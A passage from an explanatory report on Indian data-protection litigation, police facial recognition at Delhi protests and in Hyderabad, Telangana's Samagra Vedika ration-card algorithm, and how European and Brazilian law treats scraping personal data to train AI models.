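| 17 November | Not confirmed | Hearing listed for all the petitions |

On 16 February the judges said they would not use an interim order to "thwart a regime introduced by Parliament" before hearing the case (Telangana Today, 2026). A stay would have had limited effect, because only two of the provisions Nayak challenges, section 44(3) and rule 17, were in force.

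Jain (2026), in *'Some Creases To Be Ironed Out,' Supreme Court Refers Pleas*, says only that the judges referred the case to a larger bench, and ThePrint quotes them as leaving the bench to be "decided by the CJI", the Chief Justice of India. Some reports, including Board Stewardship's *SC Referred Petitions Challenging DPDP Act To A Five-Judge Bench*, say the bench will have five judges, but that appears to be an inference. The Chief Justice controls which judges sit on a case, so the reference has no practical effect until he forms the bench. He had not done so by 27 October, when The News Minute's *SC seeks Union govt response to media body's petition* (2026) named three judges.

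Five judges is still a reasonable guess for the size of the larger bench, because Article 145(3) of the Constitution requires at least five to decide a case that involves a substantial question of constitutional interpretation. The hearings before three judges are consistent with this, because three judges can issue notices and manage the case before a larger bench decides it. The Court has referred the case to a larger bench but has not yet formed it or specified its size.

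The number of judges affects which precedents the bench must follow, as well as the timetable. A bench of three must follow the Aadhaar judgment and *Kaushal Kishor*, both of which came from benches of five. Another bench of five would normally follow them too, but if it disagreed, it could ask the Chief Justice for a bench of seven. Nine judges decided the 2017 privacy ruling, so only a larger bench could overrule it.

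The Digital News Publishers Association, which represents 21 outlets, including Network18 and NDTV, filed the publishers' petition. Roy and Chatterjee (2026), in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*, report that its counsel argued that the lack of a journalism exemption amounts to "pre-censorship". The association also asked for a stay. Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026) reports that the Court issued notice on that request, which would leave it open, while EconoTimes' *India's Supreme Court Issues Notice on Publishers' Data Law Challenge* (2026) says that the Court declined interim relief. On either account, the Court did not suspend anything that day.

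The Supreme Court listed the petition with the pending ones for 17 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026). It is unclear whether the hearing took place or what the Court ordered. The February refusal of a stay may no longer reflect the current position, so a developer or ministry planning for May 2027 would need to check the latest order in Writ Petition (Civil) No. 177 of 2026.

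### What the government has answered

At the August hearing, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta said the government would file its reply within two weeks and justify the legislation, which would remain "subject to judicial review", according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to DPDP Act*. It is unclear whether the government has filed that reply. In public, it has responded to the arguments about journalism and the right to information, but has largely not addressed those about surveillance.

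The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, responded to the publishers on 28 October. Prokerala's *Journalistic freedom guaranteed by Constitution, DPDP law does not curtail media freedom* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Act followed from the privacy ruling and that no clause requires reporters to get clearance from the subject of a story or to disclose a source. He is right that no clause mentions reporters or their sources. But section 7 does not list journalism, so reporters may still need people's consent to use their data. Section 36 is also broad enough to cover a file that identifies a source.

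Unnamed government sources went further on 7 November, telling reporters that newsrooms are not data fiduciaries because the term covers entities such as banks, insurers and telecom companies, according to The Hitavada's *Newsrooms, journalists not covered under DPDP Act, say Govt sources* (2026). The Act defines the term more broadly, as "any person" who makes the decisions about processing, which includes a newspaper that keeps a database of politicians' land holdings.

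*DPDP Act does not curtail freedom of press* (Kumar, 2026) and The Hitavada each report, from their own sources, that the government is open to amending the Act to protect journalism. An amendment would probably do little for AI developers. A newspaper could then keep its report of the trader's arrest without his consent, but a company that copied the report to train a chatbot would not be doing journalism and would still need its own basis for using his data.

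### What the public can learn about government AI

People who want to know how a government AI system works usually start with a request under the Right to Information Act, 2005. Section 44(3) of the DPDP Act, in force since November 2025, has made some of those requests easier to refuse. Previously, officials could withhold personal information only if it was unrelated to any public activity or interest, or if disclosing it would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. Even then, they had to release it if the larger public interest justified disclosure. The new clause exempts all "information which relates to personal information".

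The change should not affect requests for a ration-card system's error rate, purchase contract or test reports, because those records are mostly not about identifiable people. Officials may cite other exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. The change matters when someone wants to check the system's results. For example, a campaigner might ask for the list of families whose cards the software cancelled, so that she can visit them and find out whether the cards really were duplicates. That list is personal information, and so are the names of the officials who approved the cancellations.

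Prashant Bhushan, a lawyer for the petitioners, raised this problem in August, when he told the Court that officials could now withhold details of welfare schemes and ration cards. He also argued that the amendment goes beyond the DPDP Act's subject, digital data, because it also covers paper records. Justice Bagchi said the Court would have to consider whether Parliament can impose a "blanket prohibition" on disclosing digital personal information or must take a proportionate approach.

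The government argues that section 8(2) of the Right to Information Act still allows disclosure in the public interest. The Hindu reports an opinion, attributed to Attorney General R. Venkataramani, that this section "mandates disclosure" whenever the public interest outweighs the harm. He declined to confirm that he wrote it. The section's wording is that a public authority "may allow access", so officials can refuse more easily than the opinion suggests. If the Court adopted the opinion's stronger reading, the campaigner would recover much of what she lost, but she would have to show that the public interest outweighs the families' privacy. She could strengthen her case by asking for village-level counts first, and for names only where the counts looked wrong.

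## Facial recognition and welfare algorithms under the proportionality test

Police in Delhi and Telangana use facial recognition to search for people, and Telangana uses software to decide which families are too well off for subsidised food. Both practices began before Parliament passed the DPDP Act, and no court appears to have decided whether either satisfies the proportionality test. The answer depends largely on how often the software mistakes one person for another.

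### How a face search works

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of measurements, and compares two faces by scoring how similar their lists are. Two photographs of the same person never produce identical lists, because the light and the camera angle change, so the police have to choose a threshold score for a match. A lower threshold finds more of the people they are looking for, but also matches more strangers who resemble them.

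Delhi Police told the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, in July 2022 that they use a threshold of 80% for facial recognition matches. Biometric Update's *Indian police using 80 percent facial recognition confidence threshold* notes that The Economic Times misread this figure as the system's accuracy. The figure only measures how alike two photographs are. Two strangers can score above 80%, and how often they do depends on the software, the cameras and the number of faces in the search. According to The Hindu's *Delhi Police’s use of facial recognition technology*, the police did not explain why they chose 80%. They look for corroborating evidence when a match scores lower, rather than discarding it.

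### False matches in a large crowd

Even software that rarely errs can produce mostly wrong matches when it scans a crowd. In this example, all the numbers are invented. Suppose 50,000 people walk past police cameras at a rally, and 100 of them are in a database of 300,000 faces. The software compares every passer-by with every face in the database. If each comparison of two strangers has a one in 30 million chance of producing a match, the expected number of false matches is:

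49,900 people × 300,000 faces ÷ 30,000,000 = 499

A stricter threshold cuts that number but also misses more of the people the police are looking for.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| People in the database who walk past | 100 | 100 |
| Share of them the software finds | 90% | 70% |
| Correct matches | 90 | 70 |
| Share of other people it wrongly matches | 1% | 0.1% |
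| False matches | 499 | 50 |
| Share of all matches that are correct | 15% | 58% |

At the looser threshold, the software wrongly matches only 1% of people who are not in the database. But they outnumber the people in it by 499 to 1, so 85% of the matches are wrong.

The size of the database matters as much as the threshold. With 20,000 faces instead of 300,000, the looser threshold would produce about 33 false matches. Good software does better than this on clear, front-facing photographs, but people at a rally turn their heads, wear masks and stand in bad light.

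### What Delhi Police have built

The Delhi Police network has about 25,000 cameras, according to an Internet Freedom Foundation count cited in The News Minute's *Delhi Police’s AI surveillance network and why it’s under scrutiny*. When the home minister opened the latest phase in February 2026, 2,100 of the cameras had AI functions, and the police planned to add 10,000. Official accounts of the face database's size vary widely. A senior officer said in 2025 that it covered just over 20,000 known criminals, while other reports gave 300,000 or 350,000 records. In the example above, a database of just over 20,000 records would produce 33 false matches, and one of 300,000 would produce 499.

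The project began in January 2018, when the Delhi High Court directed the police to use facial recognition to trace missing children. That April, the central government reported that a four-day trial had identified nearly 3,000 missing children among about 45,000 in care homes. If correct, this result is a strong argument for the technology, but it is hard to reconcile with a 2% accuracy figure from the same year, which The Hindu also cites.

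Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project* also reports that facial recognition helped police make at least 200 arrests in North West Delhi since April 2024, and at least 70 for theft and snatching in North Delhi between September and November 2024. Neither figure shows how many innocent people the police stopped, or how many of the suspects they would have caught without it.

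After the Delhi riots of February 2020, the home minister, Amit Shah, told Parliament that facial recognition had identified 1,922 perpetrators, according to The Wire. The police commissioner at the time told Coda Story that the technology had identified 137 of the 231 people whom officers arrested on the basis of video footage. Both figures may be accurate, since the first counts identifications and the second counts arrests. *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), a Pulitzer Center investigation with The Wire, found that police had arrested some people solely on a facial recognition match, without solid evidence to support it.

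### The 2,873 matches at Jantar Mantar

In July 2026, students gathered at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's main protest site, over irregularities in the national medical entrance exam. The police put four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits. *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that the cameras compared faces with the police database in real time and alerted officers when they found a wanted person. Police sources said the system did not use Aadhaar records.

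The police later told the Supreme Court that they had identified 2,873 people between 20 and 26 July. According to Bar and Bench's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, the police said they had used the system only on people with criminal records and had not watched the crowd indiscriminately. That describes the people the system matched, but to find them the cameras also had to scan the faces of people without records.

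The police also said that their database covers only people accused of serious offences. Yet 1,884 of the 2,873 fell into a catch-all category of other offences, according to Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*. The police did not say whether those they identified had been convicted, accused or just named in a case.

On 1 September the Supreme Court ended the criminal cases against the protesters but allowed the police to open one new case against the 2,873. Sabrang India's *NEET Protests* (2026) reports that the case may concern only bodily harm and damage to public property, and that those affected keep their legal remedies. Supreme Court Observer's *SC quashes Jantar Mantar protest FIRs across India* quotes Chief Justice Surya Kant as saying, "We don't say they are offenders". The lawyer Vrinda Grover pointed out that the police had claimed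 only that these people were at the site, not that they had committed an offence there.

Three days later, newspapers reported that some of the people the software had placed at the protest could not have been there. *Delhi Police Facial Recognition Flaw* (Sankpal, 2026) credits the finding to The Indian Express, which had checked police, jail and court records. According to Civilsdaily, the newspaper checked 205 people on the list, most of them accused of murder or rape, and at least 25 were in Delhi's jails at the time of the protest.

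The 12% figure can't be applied to all 2,873 matches, because people accused of murder are more likely to be in jail than others on the list. Jail records also miss some errors, such as confusing a student with a murder suspect who was out on bail. Suppose, as a guess, that a quarter of the murder suspects were in jail in July, and that the software was as likely to confuse a passer-by with a jailed suspect as with a free one. The 25 errors would then imply about 100 wrong matches among the 205.

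### Delhi's system, step by step

The police's case is weakest on the first step of the test, which requires a law. In August 2025 the Home Ministry told Parliament that the system operates under a Delhi Police order of 9 June 2022. The order lets the police look for "suspected individuals or known criminals", but an internal order is not a law, as the Supreme Court held about police regulations in *Kharak Singh*. The ministry had earlier traced its national facial recognition system to a 2009 Cabinet note, which Carnegie Endowment (2020) rejects as a legal basis for the same reason. The High Court's 2018 direction covered only missing children.

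A.A. Rahim, a member of the Rajya Sabha, has asked the Supreme Court to stop the police from using facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until Parliament authorises it. In *Writ Petition under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*, Rahim (2026) argues that the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022 does not authorise this use, because it covers people such as convicts, those under arrest and those in preventive detention. The Act goes slightly further than that, since a magistrate can also order other people to give measurements for an investigation, but such an order applies to a particular person, which is very different from scanning a crowd.

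The general duty to prevent crime, which the police could cite as their authority, may justify an officer watching a crowd for a face she remembers, but it is a weak basis for comparing thousands of people with a database. Rahim cites *District Registrar and Collector v. Canara Bank* (2005), in which the Supreme Court objected to "roving" inquiries into people's data without reasonable cause.

If Parliament passed a law, the police would easily satisfy the next two steps. Catching wanted criminals is a legitimate aim, and the arrests in North West Delhi suggest that face searches sometimes help. Deterring protest would not be a legitimate aim, and Rahim alleges that officers threatened to send students' photographs to their parents and colleges. The police deny any illegal snooping and say that they record protests to keep order. The Delhi High Court is hearing a separate petition about the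 filming, and Solicitor General Tushar Mehta told it that protesters film and post videos themselves. But posting a video does not involve comparing a protester's face with a list of suspects, as facial recognition does.

The police would have more trouble showing that no equally effective method is less intrusive. They could limit the watchlist to people with outstanding warrants and delete non-matching faces within seconds, or they could wait until someone throws a stone and then search for that person. Either method would serve the stated aim, and a shorter watchlist would also produce fewer errors. The police might fairly object that waiting prevents nothing, but that objection does not apply to a shorter watchlist.

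The government's argument on the balance of harm and benefit relies on what officers do after a match. Mehta told the Supreme Court on 18 August that a match leads to field verification, not immediate action (LiveLaw, 2026). Verification would answer much of the objection if officers always did it properly, but the riot cases suggest that they have not. While verification was still pending, the police also gave the Court a list of 2,873 people and asked to open a case against them. Checking the list against prison records first would have removed at least 25 names.

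The last step concerns safeguards, and here too the police can point to few. No published rule sets the threshold or how long the police may keep a protester's facial data, or requires them to tell people they have been matched. The Internet Freedom Foundation says the police introduced the technology without a privacy assessment. If the Supreme Court is reluctant to ban face searches, it could require a senior officer's written order for each event, independent review and prompt deletion, much as it did for phone tapping in 1996.

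On 13 August the Court agreed to hear Rahim's petition along with earlier ones on the subject, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest*. As of December 2026, the Court does not appear to have ruled on whether the system is lawful. The order of 1 September does not settle the question either, because the judges said it should not serve as a precedent.

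### S.Q. Masood's case in Telangana

The older test case began in Hyderabad in 2021, when police officers stopped the activist S.Q. Masood during a Covid lockdown and asked him to take off his mask. He told The Record that they photographed him, his vehicle and its number plate. Masood expected a traffic ticket, but none came. He sent the police a legal notice, received no answer, and sued the State that December. He wants the Telangana High Court to stop the police from using facial recognition altogether.

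The Hyderabad commissioner, C.V. Anand, defended the technology in an affidavit. MediaNama (2023) reports that the police use it to prevent crime and identify suspects and missing people. Jha (2023), in *Hyderabad Police justify facial recognition surveillance, top cop denies using it*, quotes the police as denying that they use it covertly or without consent. The claim about consent is hard to reconcile with Masood's account. The police filed their response around the start of 2023, and the High Court does not appear to have decided the case since.

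Police officers in Hyderabad can search for a face from their phones. Fortune (2022) reported that when an official demonstrated the app on a woman reporter in January 2022, it returned five possible matches with criminals in the state database within seconds, and three of them were men. When the app returns several candidates, the officer has to pick the right one or realise that none is right. Anand told Fortune that the police delete photographs of traffic and mask offenders once they are sure a court won't need them. This is sensible, but a future commissioner could end the practice.

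Masood's case is in some ways easier to decide than Rahim's. Nobody has suggested that the police suspected Masood of a crime. If they wanted to enforce the mask rule, they could have asked for his name, so it is hard to argue that a face search was necessary. A judgment for him might therefore cover only street stops and leave open whether police may scan a crowd.

A ruling in either case would affect many other systems. The Reporters' Collective's *Banned in Europe, Scanning Faces in India* reports that one Spanish company supplies the software for hundreds of railway stations in eastern India, for Ahmedabad's control rooms and for Tihar, Delhi's largest prison complex.

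### Police face searches after May 2027

The Act will change very little for the police, because section 17(1)(c) exempts them from most of it when they prevent or investigate offences. If the software wrongly placed a man at Jantar Mantar, he would have no right under the Act to see the match or have it corrected. The same exemption lets the police search for a missing child who may have been kidnapped without first finding a parent to consent.

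The remaining duties, on security and contractors, matter here because private companies supplied the surveillance vehicle and, according to Rahim, smart spectacles that officers used at the protest. If a hacker stole the facial data of thousands of protesters from a supplier, the Board could penalise the police. A supplier that kept the data to improve its own software would need its own legal basis.

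Such a supplier would have a weak argument that the public-data exclusion applies because people who attend a rally make their faces public. A woman who walks past a camera shows her face to the people around her, but the police create the recording and the measurements, and she has published neither. The argument would be stronger for her own video of the rally, posted on an open page.

### How Samagra Vedika matches records

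Telangana's Samagra Vedika matches people by name and address, roughly as facial recognition matches them by face. The company Posidex built it in 2016 for the Hyderabad police to profile people of interest. The state tried it on food rations the same year and was using it for most welfare schemes by 2018, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera.

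A family can get a ration card in Telangana if its annual income is below ₹1.5 lakh in a village or ₹2 lakh in a city. The family must not own a four-wheeler or a business such as a shop, and no member may have a regular job. Software searches up to 30 government databases for evidence that a family is ineligible, such as a car registration. But clerks spell the same name in different ways, and many databases share no common identity number, so the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person.

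Amnesty International (2024) describes how this technique, entity resolution, generally works. Telangana had about 38 crore (380 million) records, which would make some 72 million billion pairs, far too many to compare. The software therefore groups records that look broadly alike and compares only those within a group. It scores each pair on details such as name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name, then joins the records that score above a threshold into one profile.

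Suppose the name counts for a hypothetical 60% of the score and the address for 40%. "Syed Ali" and "Syed Hyder Ali" might score 0.8 for their names and 0.9 for addresses in the same neighbourhood, for a total of 0.84. The software would treat them as one man if the threshold were 0.8, and as two if it were 0.9. But the higher threshold would also miss a car owner who had shortened his name on his ration card.

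The software confused Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller in Hyderabad, with Syed Hyder Ali and attributed the other man's car to him. Syed Ali's wife, Bismillah Bee, had lost her ration card in 2016, and in 2021 officials rejected her application to renew it because of the car. She traced the real owner with the help of a charity. Officials then accepted that the software was wrong but refused her again, saying the family earned too much. The investigation found that this was untrue.

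### What the re-check found

Telangana cancelled more than 18.6 lakh (1.86 million) ration cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, without notifying the families. It is unclear how many of these decisions came from Samagra Vedika, which did not exist until 2016. Some of the cancelled cards must have been duplicates or have belonged to families that no longer qualified.

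Masood, the activist in the facial recognition case, also challenged the cancellations. His lawyer argued in the Supreme Court that cancelling cards by algorithm violated the privacy ruling, The News Minute reports. The judges focused on procedure. They learned that the state had cancelled the cards without giving the families notice or a hearing, or visiting their homes, and they called basic nutrition through the ration system a statutory right, according to The Hindu's *Supreme Court slams Telangana for ‘en masse’ cancellation*. In April 2022 they ordered officials to check the roughly 19 lakh cancelled cards through field visits.

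By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for a re-check and processed 205,734. It approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%. According to the Pulitzer Center investigation, the state had therefore wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards, but the true rate for all 19 lakh could be higher or lower. Families with a good case were probably more likely to apply, which would make 7.5% too high. But many eligible families may never have heard of the re-check, and officials may have repeated old mistakes, as they did with Bee. Still, at least 15,471 families had to wait for cards that the state agreed, on re-checking, they should have.

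The government had put the error rate at under 5%, but that figure measures how often the software links a house or vehicle to the wrong person, so it can't be compared directly with the share of cancelled cards that officials restored. The state had issued 89.9 lakh ration cards over ten years, so wrong links on even 1% of them would affect about 90,000 households.

Amnesty International planned to measure the errors independently by sending made-up records to EntityMatch, the general product behind Samagra Vedika, and seeing which ones it joined. Its researchers gave up after a year, largely because access cost too much. The state had already refused to release the source code to journalists, saying that Posidex had rights over it.

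### Samagra Vedika, step by step

The state has more statutory support for Samagra Vedika than the police have for facial recognition. The National Food Security Act, 2013 requires states to identify eligible households, and section 12 encourages them to use information technology to prevent the diversion of food. Those provisions could well support a check of the vehicle register, but it is hard to read them as permission to build a profile of every resident, including criminal history and electricity use. The majority in the Aadhaar judgment relied on information staying in separate silos, and the purpose of Samagra Vedika is to join them.

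Nobody disputes the aim of preventing welfare fraud. India spends roughly 13% of its national income on welfare, and false claims and corrupt officials have long taken some of it. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, told Al Jazeera that inspections by officials had been opaque and open to corruption. Software cannot be bribed, and it can find a car owner whom an inspector has agreed to overlook, so it is rationally connected to the aim even though it makes mistakes. Ranjan said that departments had tested the software on samples and found very high accuracy, but the state has not published those tests, and a court would want to see them.

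The state could have used the software less intrusively by searching only the databases that bear on eligibility and sending someone to visit the family before cancelling its card. Such visits are feasible, since The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* reports that officials later went to applicants' homes to look for vehicles and check electricity bills. Visits bring back some opportunity for bribes, but less than when officials decide alone, because they must explain any decision that differs from the software's result.

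Bee's case shows what is at stake in the balancing step of the proportionality test. For Bee, a widow who peels garlic for a living, 12 kilograms of rice cost ₹468 more at the market price than at the ration price. The state saves very little when it wrongly refuses one family. But Amnesty International points out that a government still has a reason to accept such errors, because it has to find enough fraud to justify the cost of the software.

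The worst failure was procedural. The rules let officials overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but families often heard nothing until the shop refused them, and then had to prove that they did not own a car. Giving them notice and a chance to reply would have been a small burden. A court that found the law adequate could let the state keep using the software but require both, and the Supreme Court's 2022 order already went partway toward this. Even winning in court did not bring food quickly. The Reporters' Collective reported that the Telangana High Court found two women eligible in November 2023, but that they had to wait until the state issued new cards.

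### Newer checks on benefits

Telangana kept the software, and South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that the state was using it to check new applications. In July 2025, the state began handing out more than 5.6 lakh new cards. Hyderabad News Hunt's *Telangana targets one lakh Indiramma houses with AI-driven verification* reports that officials running a housing scheme now use AI to compare applicants' Aadhaar numbers with several databases before paying construction bills. A common identity number should prevent errors like the one in Syed Ali's case, provided each database recorded the number correctly, but it also makes it much easier to assemble a complete profile of a person.

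Indian states have deleted 2.49 crore (24.9 million) ration cards since 2020. Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* attributes some of the deletions to failures in electronic identity checks. The total does not show how many of the affected families still qualified.

Since July 2025 the central government has required workers at anganwadis, the local centres that feed young children and mothers, to match a woman's face with a stored photograph before giving her food to take home. Because the software compares each face with only one photograph, it produces far fewer false matches than a crowd search, and the main danger is that it fails to recognise the right woman. If it failed 2% of the time (an invented rate), 20 of every 1,000 eligible women would go home without food unless the worker could use another method. A register and a worker who knows the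 mothers in her village might work almost as well, and the government would have to show that the fraud they miss justifies checking everyone's face.

### Welfare software after May 2027

The Act will help families in Bee's position more than it helps protesters, because the accuracy duty applies when the state decides about a ration card. The car register was correct about Syed Hyder Ali, but Syed Ali's profile falsely listed Syed Hyder Ali's car as his. The state could not excuse that error by saying that each original record was right. If it relied on section 7(b), it would also struggle to justify using thirty databases under the rule that it use only the data it needs.

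The state might avoid that rule by relying on section 7(c) instead. It could also call the whole exercise fraud detection. Section 17(1)(c) would then lift even the accuracy duty, and a family that the software had confused with another could not demand a correction. A court should reject that label for most families, because someone who earns slightly too much has not committed an offence unless she lied about it. But the state could still use the exemption for those it suspected of lying, and some of that suspicion would come from the software's mistakes.

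## Laws that weigh interests instead of requiring consent: the European Union, the United Kingdom and Brazil

From May 2027, a developer in India will need a wedding guest's consent to train on a photograph of her that a friend has posted publicly, but the Act will not stop the developer from copying the friend's public photograph of himself. The laws of the European Union, the United Kingdom and Brazil protect both people, but they may let a developer train on both photographs without asking either person if the developer's reasons for using the data outweigh the harm.

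### Public data stays inside the law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows processing on six grounds, including consent and legitimate interests. The legitimate interests ground, in Article 6(1)(f), covers processing that a company or someone else needs for a legitimate aim, unless the rights and interests of the people whose data is processed override that aim. The UK kept this ground when it left the EU, and Brazil's 2018 data protection law has a similar one.

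None of the three has an exclusion like India's section 3(c)(ii). Of the thousand scraped pages in the earlier example, 400 fell outside the Indian Act, but European law would cover all thousand. The nearest European equivalent only lifts the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data if the person has "manifestly" made it public, and the developer still needs one of the six grounds. Brazil goes further and waives consent for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but they keep their other rights, and anyone who uses public data must consider why it was published.

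European regulators doubt that consent can work for scraping, as Indian critics do. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, which cover private developers. It concluded that consent would "most probably not be an applicable legal basis", because a developer has no dealings with the people whose pages it copies. People also do not consent by posting on an open page, or by using a site that has no file telling crawlers to stay away. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, so the final text may differ.

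### The three steps

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator requested, is the fullest account of how legitimate interests apply to AI. A developer relying on legitimate interests must pass a three-step test and document how it did so.

A developer first needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify, as can detecting fraud. Most developers will pass this step. If a developer doesn't yet know what people will use a general-purpose model for, the draft guidelines recommend that it at least state whether the aim is commercial, public or scientific.

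The second step is necessity. The data must help to achieve the aim, and there must be no less intrusive method that would work equally well. Using personal data is unnecessary if the developer could build the model without it. A chatbot may need to learn how tenants complain about landlords, but it doesn't need the tenants' phone numbers, which software can easily find and remove. An Indian court would apply much the same requirement to a ministry under the proportionality test, but in Europe it also binds private companies.

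At the third step, the developer balances its interest against the effect on people. Location and financial data weigh heavily, as does indiscriminate, large-scale collection. The developer must also consider what people could reasonably expect, and a line in a privacy policy isn't enough by itself to make them expect the processing. The EDPB pointed to a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, in which the EU's Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could justify processing that users did not expect.

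A developer that would otherwise fail the balancing step can add safeguards. It might replace real names with invented ones, or wait between collecting the data and training on it to give people time to object. Measures the law already requires do not count as extra safeguards.

The draft guidelines give two contrasting examples. A company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator, without protecting the data or limiting misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interests. The balancing test will generally favour a developer that trains a text model only on open pages that people manifestly made public themselves, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation and lists its sources. So European regulators find it easiest to approve the use of data that Indian law leaves entirely unregulated, but they attach conditions.

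A company that trains a model despite failing the test can also create legal problems for its customers. According to the Opinion, if the model still holds personal data, a business that deploys it should make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. If the model is anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect its later use.

### Notice and the right to object

A European developer normally has to tell people that it has their data. Under the draft guidelines, it need not write to each person if that would take disproportionate effort, as with twenty years of forum posts without names, but it must publish the information instead, including its sources. If it fine-tunes a model on recent messages from a closed group of 5,000 people and has their email addresses, it should contact each of them.

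If a company uses a person's data on the ground of legitimate interests, she can object for reasons arising from her own situation. The company must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests. Someone who posted about migraines under her own name might object because she is applying for jobs. The Pune teacher will have no such right under the Indian Act, because it does not cover posts she made public herself.

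Objecting to the use of personal data works much better before training than afterwards. The EDPB accepts that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model, so it suggests letting people opt out before training starts, without giving a reason. The GDPR doesn't require companies to offer such an opt-out.

### Sensitive data

The GDPR is stricter about data on matters such as health, religion, political opinion and sexual orientation. It forbids processing this data unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. A developer can use the "manifestly made public" exception for the migraine post if the woman wrote it herself, but not if her cousin did.

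No filter will catch every post that reveals someone else's sensitive data. The European Data Protection Board therefore relies on *GC and Others* (2019), in which the Court of Justice held that a search engine must respect the ban on processing such data only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, this reasoning applies to scraping only if the developer's activity resembles a search engine's in relevant ways and the developer collects sensitive data only incidentally. It must also be difficult or impossible for the developer to assess how much sensitive data it is processing.

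The comparison is debatable, because a search engine can remove a link within minutes, while a developer may have to retrain its model. India's Act avoids this difficulty because it has no separate category for sensitive data, so a public post about the writer's own depression gets no more protection than one about her favourite cricketer.

### The tagged photo and the news report

A developer building an image model could easily show a legitimate interest in using the wedding photograph. It would be harder to show that using it is necessary, because the model can learn what a wedding looks like from pictures with blurred faces and no name tags. For the balancing step, the EDPB generally considers people more likely to expect reuse of data they made public themselves, but the guest did not post the picture. What the platform told its users also matters, though the guest may not be one of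 them.

A developer therefore has a reasonable case if it removes her name, blurs her face and honours objections, but a poor one if it keeps her name next to her face. If the ceremony reveals her religion, the rule on sensitive data may also apply.

In Europe too, the developer may be unable to use the report on the trader's arrest. Article 10 of the GDPR allows private companies to process data about criminal convictions and offences only if a law authorises it, and in *GC and Others* the Court treated reports of criminal proceedings as such data. Using a report that the same trader had opened a warehouse would be much easier to justify.

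| Data | India from May 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A blogger's post about her own hobbies | Outside the Act | Training usually possible with safeguards, and she can object |
| A guest in a friend's wedding photo | Consent | Possible if the developer removes identifying details and she can object |
| A news report that a trader opened a warehouse | Consent, except for facts he made public himself | Usually possible with safeguards |
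| A news report of the trader's arrest | Consent | Doubtful unless a law authorises it |
| A leaked list of hospital patients | Consent, which nobody will give | Forbidden in practice |

The two systems differ most in the first three rows. Indian law gives the guest a veto and the blogger no say, whereas European law gives both a conditional right to object.

### Meta, the Irish regulator and the Cologne court

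The first large test was Meta's plan to start training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts on 26 June 2024. Meta's lead regulator under the GDPR is Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because Meta has its main EU office in Ireland. The commission asked Meta to wait, and Meta paused the plan in mid-June. In September the commission asked the EDPB for the opinion that became Opinion 28/2024.

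Meta announced a revised plan in April 2025, and the commission let it proceed. By then Meta had improved its notices and objection form, given users more time to object, and added filters and steps to remove identifying details. The commission also required Meta to report on how well these measures worked. It had been tougher on X in August 2024, when it went to court over the use of Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop using the disputed posts.

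A German consumer association tried to block Meta's revised plan to train AI on user data. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, Meta would use the public data of all adult users, including old posts, unless they expressly objected. The association argued that data would be hard to retrieve once it had gone into a model. On 23 May 2025, four days before training was due to start, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an injunction.

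Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that Meta relied on its economic interest in developing and selling a new AI product. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the judges reasoned that disclosing the posts created no risk of further harm because they were already public. They also gave weight to Meta's removal of identifying details and to users' ability to keep their data out by objecting or making their posts private. They treated June 2024, when Meta first planned to start, as the turning point in what users could expect.

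The point about public data is the weakest part of this reasoning. The plurality in India's privacy ruling recognised that scattered facts can reveal much more once someone combines them. Removing names from the training data reduces that danger but doesn't end it.

The court went further on sensitive data. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that it applied the "manifestly made public" exception to what users post about themselves on public accounts. For sensitive facts about other people, the judges held that the ban applies only once the person asks for removal, though they were not entirely sure about this point. On that approach, Meta could train on the wedding guest's picture until she complained, even if it revealed her religion. To complain, she would have to know that the picture existed and that Meta was using it.

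The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the ruling convincing and in line with the Irish regulator's assessment. But the ruling has limited authority because the judges made it in summary proceedings. Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued ruling* notes that it is final only for those proceedings. A court that hears full evidence, or the Court of Justice, could decide differently.

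### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority acted after training had finished. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had published more information about training, added an age check and created a form that let Europeans, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the processing of their data.

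In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough with people and had failed to report a data breach. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. At an assumed ₹100 to the euro, the fine equals ₹150 crore, three times the Indian cap for training without a legal basis.

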